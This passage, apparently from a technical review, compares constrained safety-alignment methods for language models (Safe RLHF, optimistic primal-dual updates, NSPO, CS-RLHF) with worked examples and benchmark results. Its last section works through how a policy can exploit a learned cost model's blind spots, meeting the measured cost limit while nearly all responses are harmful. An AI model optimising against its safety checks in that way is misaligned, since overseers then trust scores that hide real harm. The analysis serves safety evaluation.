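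The limit these policies had to meet is unclear. The published settings list d as −0.4 and −0.5, but no policy could meet a negative limit when costs lie between 0 and 1. If these were the limits, the penalty would always apply and the method would be a plain weighted sum. More likely, the code adds d to the average cost, as Safe RLHF does, which would make the actual limits 0.4 and 0.5. A limit of 0.5 would allow about half of the responses to be harmful, and Alpaca-7B would have started close to it.

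### Multiplier updates that settle down

Li and colleagues keep the multiplier but change how it is updated. They worry that the standard method may find a good policy only on average over training, whereas developers release the final policy. In the simplest problem of this kind, where the objective is the product of the two variables, standard updates circle the solution and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per update, or 64% over 100 updates.

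Li and colleagues' method, optimistic primal-dual (OPD), predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses these predictions to compute the actual updates. They prove that the distance from the latest policy and multiplier to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. This result requires strict feasibility, bounded rewards and exact optimisation over all possible policies, but not a feasible reference model. For neural networks, an error remains that depends partly on the smallest probability the policy gives to any response. That probability is tiny for long responses. For example, a response of 100 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a probability below 10⁻³⁰.

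They illustrate the method with one prompt and two responses, much like the example above, but the reference model gives the unsafe response with probability 0.3, which is also the limit. The initial policy is therefore feasible and already optimal. Standard updates oscillate and fail to converge, while OPD converges.

The KL penalty also damps such oscillations, though it can pull the policy towards violation. In this problem, small oscillations die out when the policy and multiplier change simultaneously if 0.21 times the multiplier's step size is less than β. Li and colleagues used a step size of 0.6 and β = 0.05, which does not meet this condition. With that β, the standard method should also have settled at a step size below about 0.24.

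The language-model experiment started from Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released and about 27,000 training prompts. It used a simpler version of OPD, in which the policy follows ordinary PPO-style updates and only the multiplier looks ahead. In place of the current violation vₜ, its update uses

2vₜ − vₜ₋₁

Over training, the added difference vₜ − vₜ₋₁ sums to the current violation plus a constant. The update is therefore a form of the PID method of Stooke and colleagues, applied to the logarithm of the multiplier with equal proportional and integral gains.

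Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to destabilise the standard method. OPD ended within the limit with a competitive reward, while the standard method ended with worse safety. They report the results as graphs and give no measured rate of harmful responses. The scores come from learned reward and cost models. The experiment therefore supports the claim about stability more than any claim about harm.

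### Protecting general ability without a KL penalty

Dropping the KL penalty stops pulling the model towards its unsafe initial policy, but the model may then lose general abilities. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a restriction on the direction of each update. Its algorithm, NSPO, is meant to leave the model's internal calculations on general tasks unchanged.

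Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. NSPO runs the starting model on 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks and collects the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix K. An update Δ with ΔK = 0 leaves the layer's output on those inputs unchanged, because

(W + Δ)K = WK

NSPO removes from the safety gradient every component that would change a layer's output on general inputs. If all general inputs to a layer point along the first of two axes, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). A small enough step along the remaining gradient cannot make the safety objective worse, but that gradient can be zero, and then the model learns nothing.

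Real inputs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so NSPO does not protect directions in which they vary very little. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only tasks similar to the sampled ones. Raising the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved general ability better but made the model less safe, because fewer directions remained for safety training.

NSPO also reverses the roles of safety and performance. It minimises harm under the constraint that general ability stays close to the starting model's. The starting model meets this constraint by construction, so the search begins from a feasible policy. But the method sets no harm threshold at which to stop and does not reward helpfulness.

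Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,000 examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with a separate safety classifier providing the reward. The table gives results for Llama3. The first three rows show the share of harmful responses, where lower is better, and the last three show scores on general tasks.

| Test | Start | NSPO | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 41.3% |
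| JailbreakBench | 2.0% | 1.3% | 16.3% |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 16.8% | 44.8% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.4% | 76.4% | 51.7% |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.2% | 93.2% | 52.6% |

On Qwen2.5, NSPO lowered harmful responses on HarmBench from 13.8% to 0.5% and left the general scores almost unchanged.

Both starting models had already been through safety training. With a hypothetical limit of 5%, Llama3 would have been infeasible on only two of the seven safety tests. The results are therefore weak evidence about recovery from a model like Alpaca-7B. They do show a risk of applying Safe RLHF to a model that is already fairly safe. If the average cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls and training on reward can make the model more harmful. This may explain part of the rise on HarmBench.

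The clearest evidence on the KL penalty comes from comparing NSPO with GRPO, the policy-gradient method it modifies. GRPO without the penalty made the models much safer but damaged their general abilities, while adding the penalty preserved those abilities but made the safety gains much smaller. NSPO did well on both safety and general abilities. A smaller β might have given GRPO a better balance, so the comparison does not rule out KL penalties altogether.

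### Harm that an average limit leaves in place

Dai and colleagues' first constraint required every response to every prompt to be harmless. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because the stricter version was difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning. The average permits individual harmful responses, and because Safe RLHF's costs can be negative, very safe responses can also offset dangerous ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of 0.

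The average also depends on the prompts. Safe RLHF's rate of harmful responses was 2.45% on its own evaluation prompts, but 43% in the JailbreakBench test by Pandit and colleagues. The two evaluations also used different judges, but a gap this large suggests that meeting a limit on one set of prompts is weak evidence that a model will meet it on prompts designed to bypass its safety training.

Later methods are meant to control more than the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes HC-RLHF, which is designed to guarantee safety with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. CS-RLHF can also generate several responses and choose the one with the best penalised score. When it chose from ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

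All of these methods rely on a learned cost model, and any harm the model misses counts as safe. In one test, the CS-RLHF cost model classified 898 responses from the CS-RLHF policy as safe, but human experts judged 56 of them unsafe. If a cost model instead flags most harmless responses, a feasible limit can appear impossible to meet, and the multiplier keeps rising.

If the cost model misses a rare kind of harmful response, optimisation can make that kind common. Suppose the cost model in the two-response example misses a kind that makes up a tenth of the harmful responses at the start. The starting model then gives recognised harm 54% of the time, missed harm 6% and the harmless response 40%. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the constrained problem gives missed harm 70% of the time and recognised harm 30%. The measured cost is exactly at the limit, but almost every response is harmful.

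The example is extreme because harmful responses always earn more reward. With β = 1, the share of harmful responses would be about 50%, since the policy stays closer to the starting model. A weaker KL penalty therefore makes it easier for the policy to move away from an unsafe starting model, but also to exploit the cost model's errors.

The final check should use judges that played no part in training. Pandit and colleagues had people and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, assess the JailbreakBench responses, and the two rates of safe responses differed by at most 4 percentage points. If independent judges find no harmful responses in a new sample of about 300, the true rate of harmful responses is below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for prompts like those in the sample.
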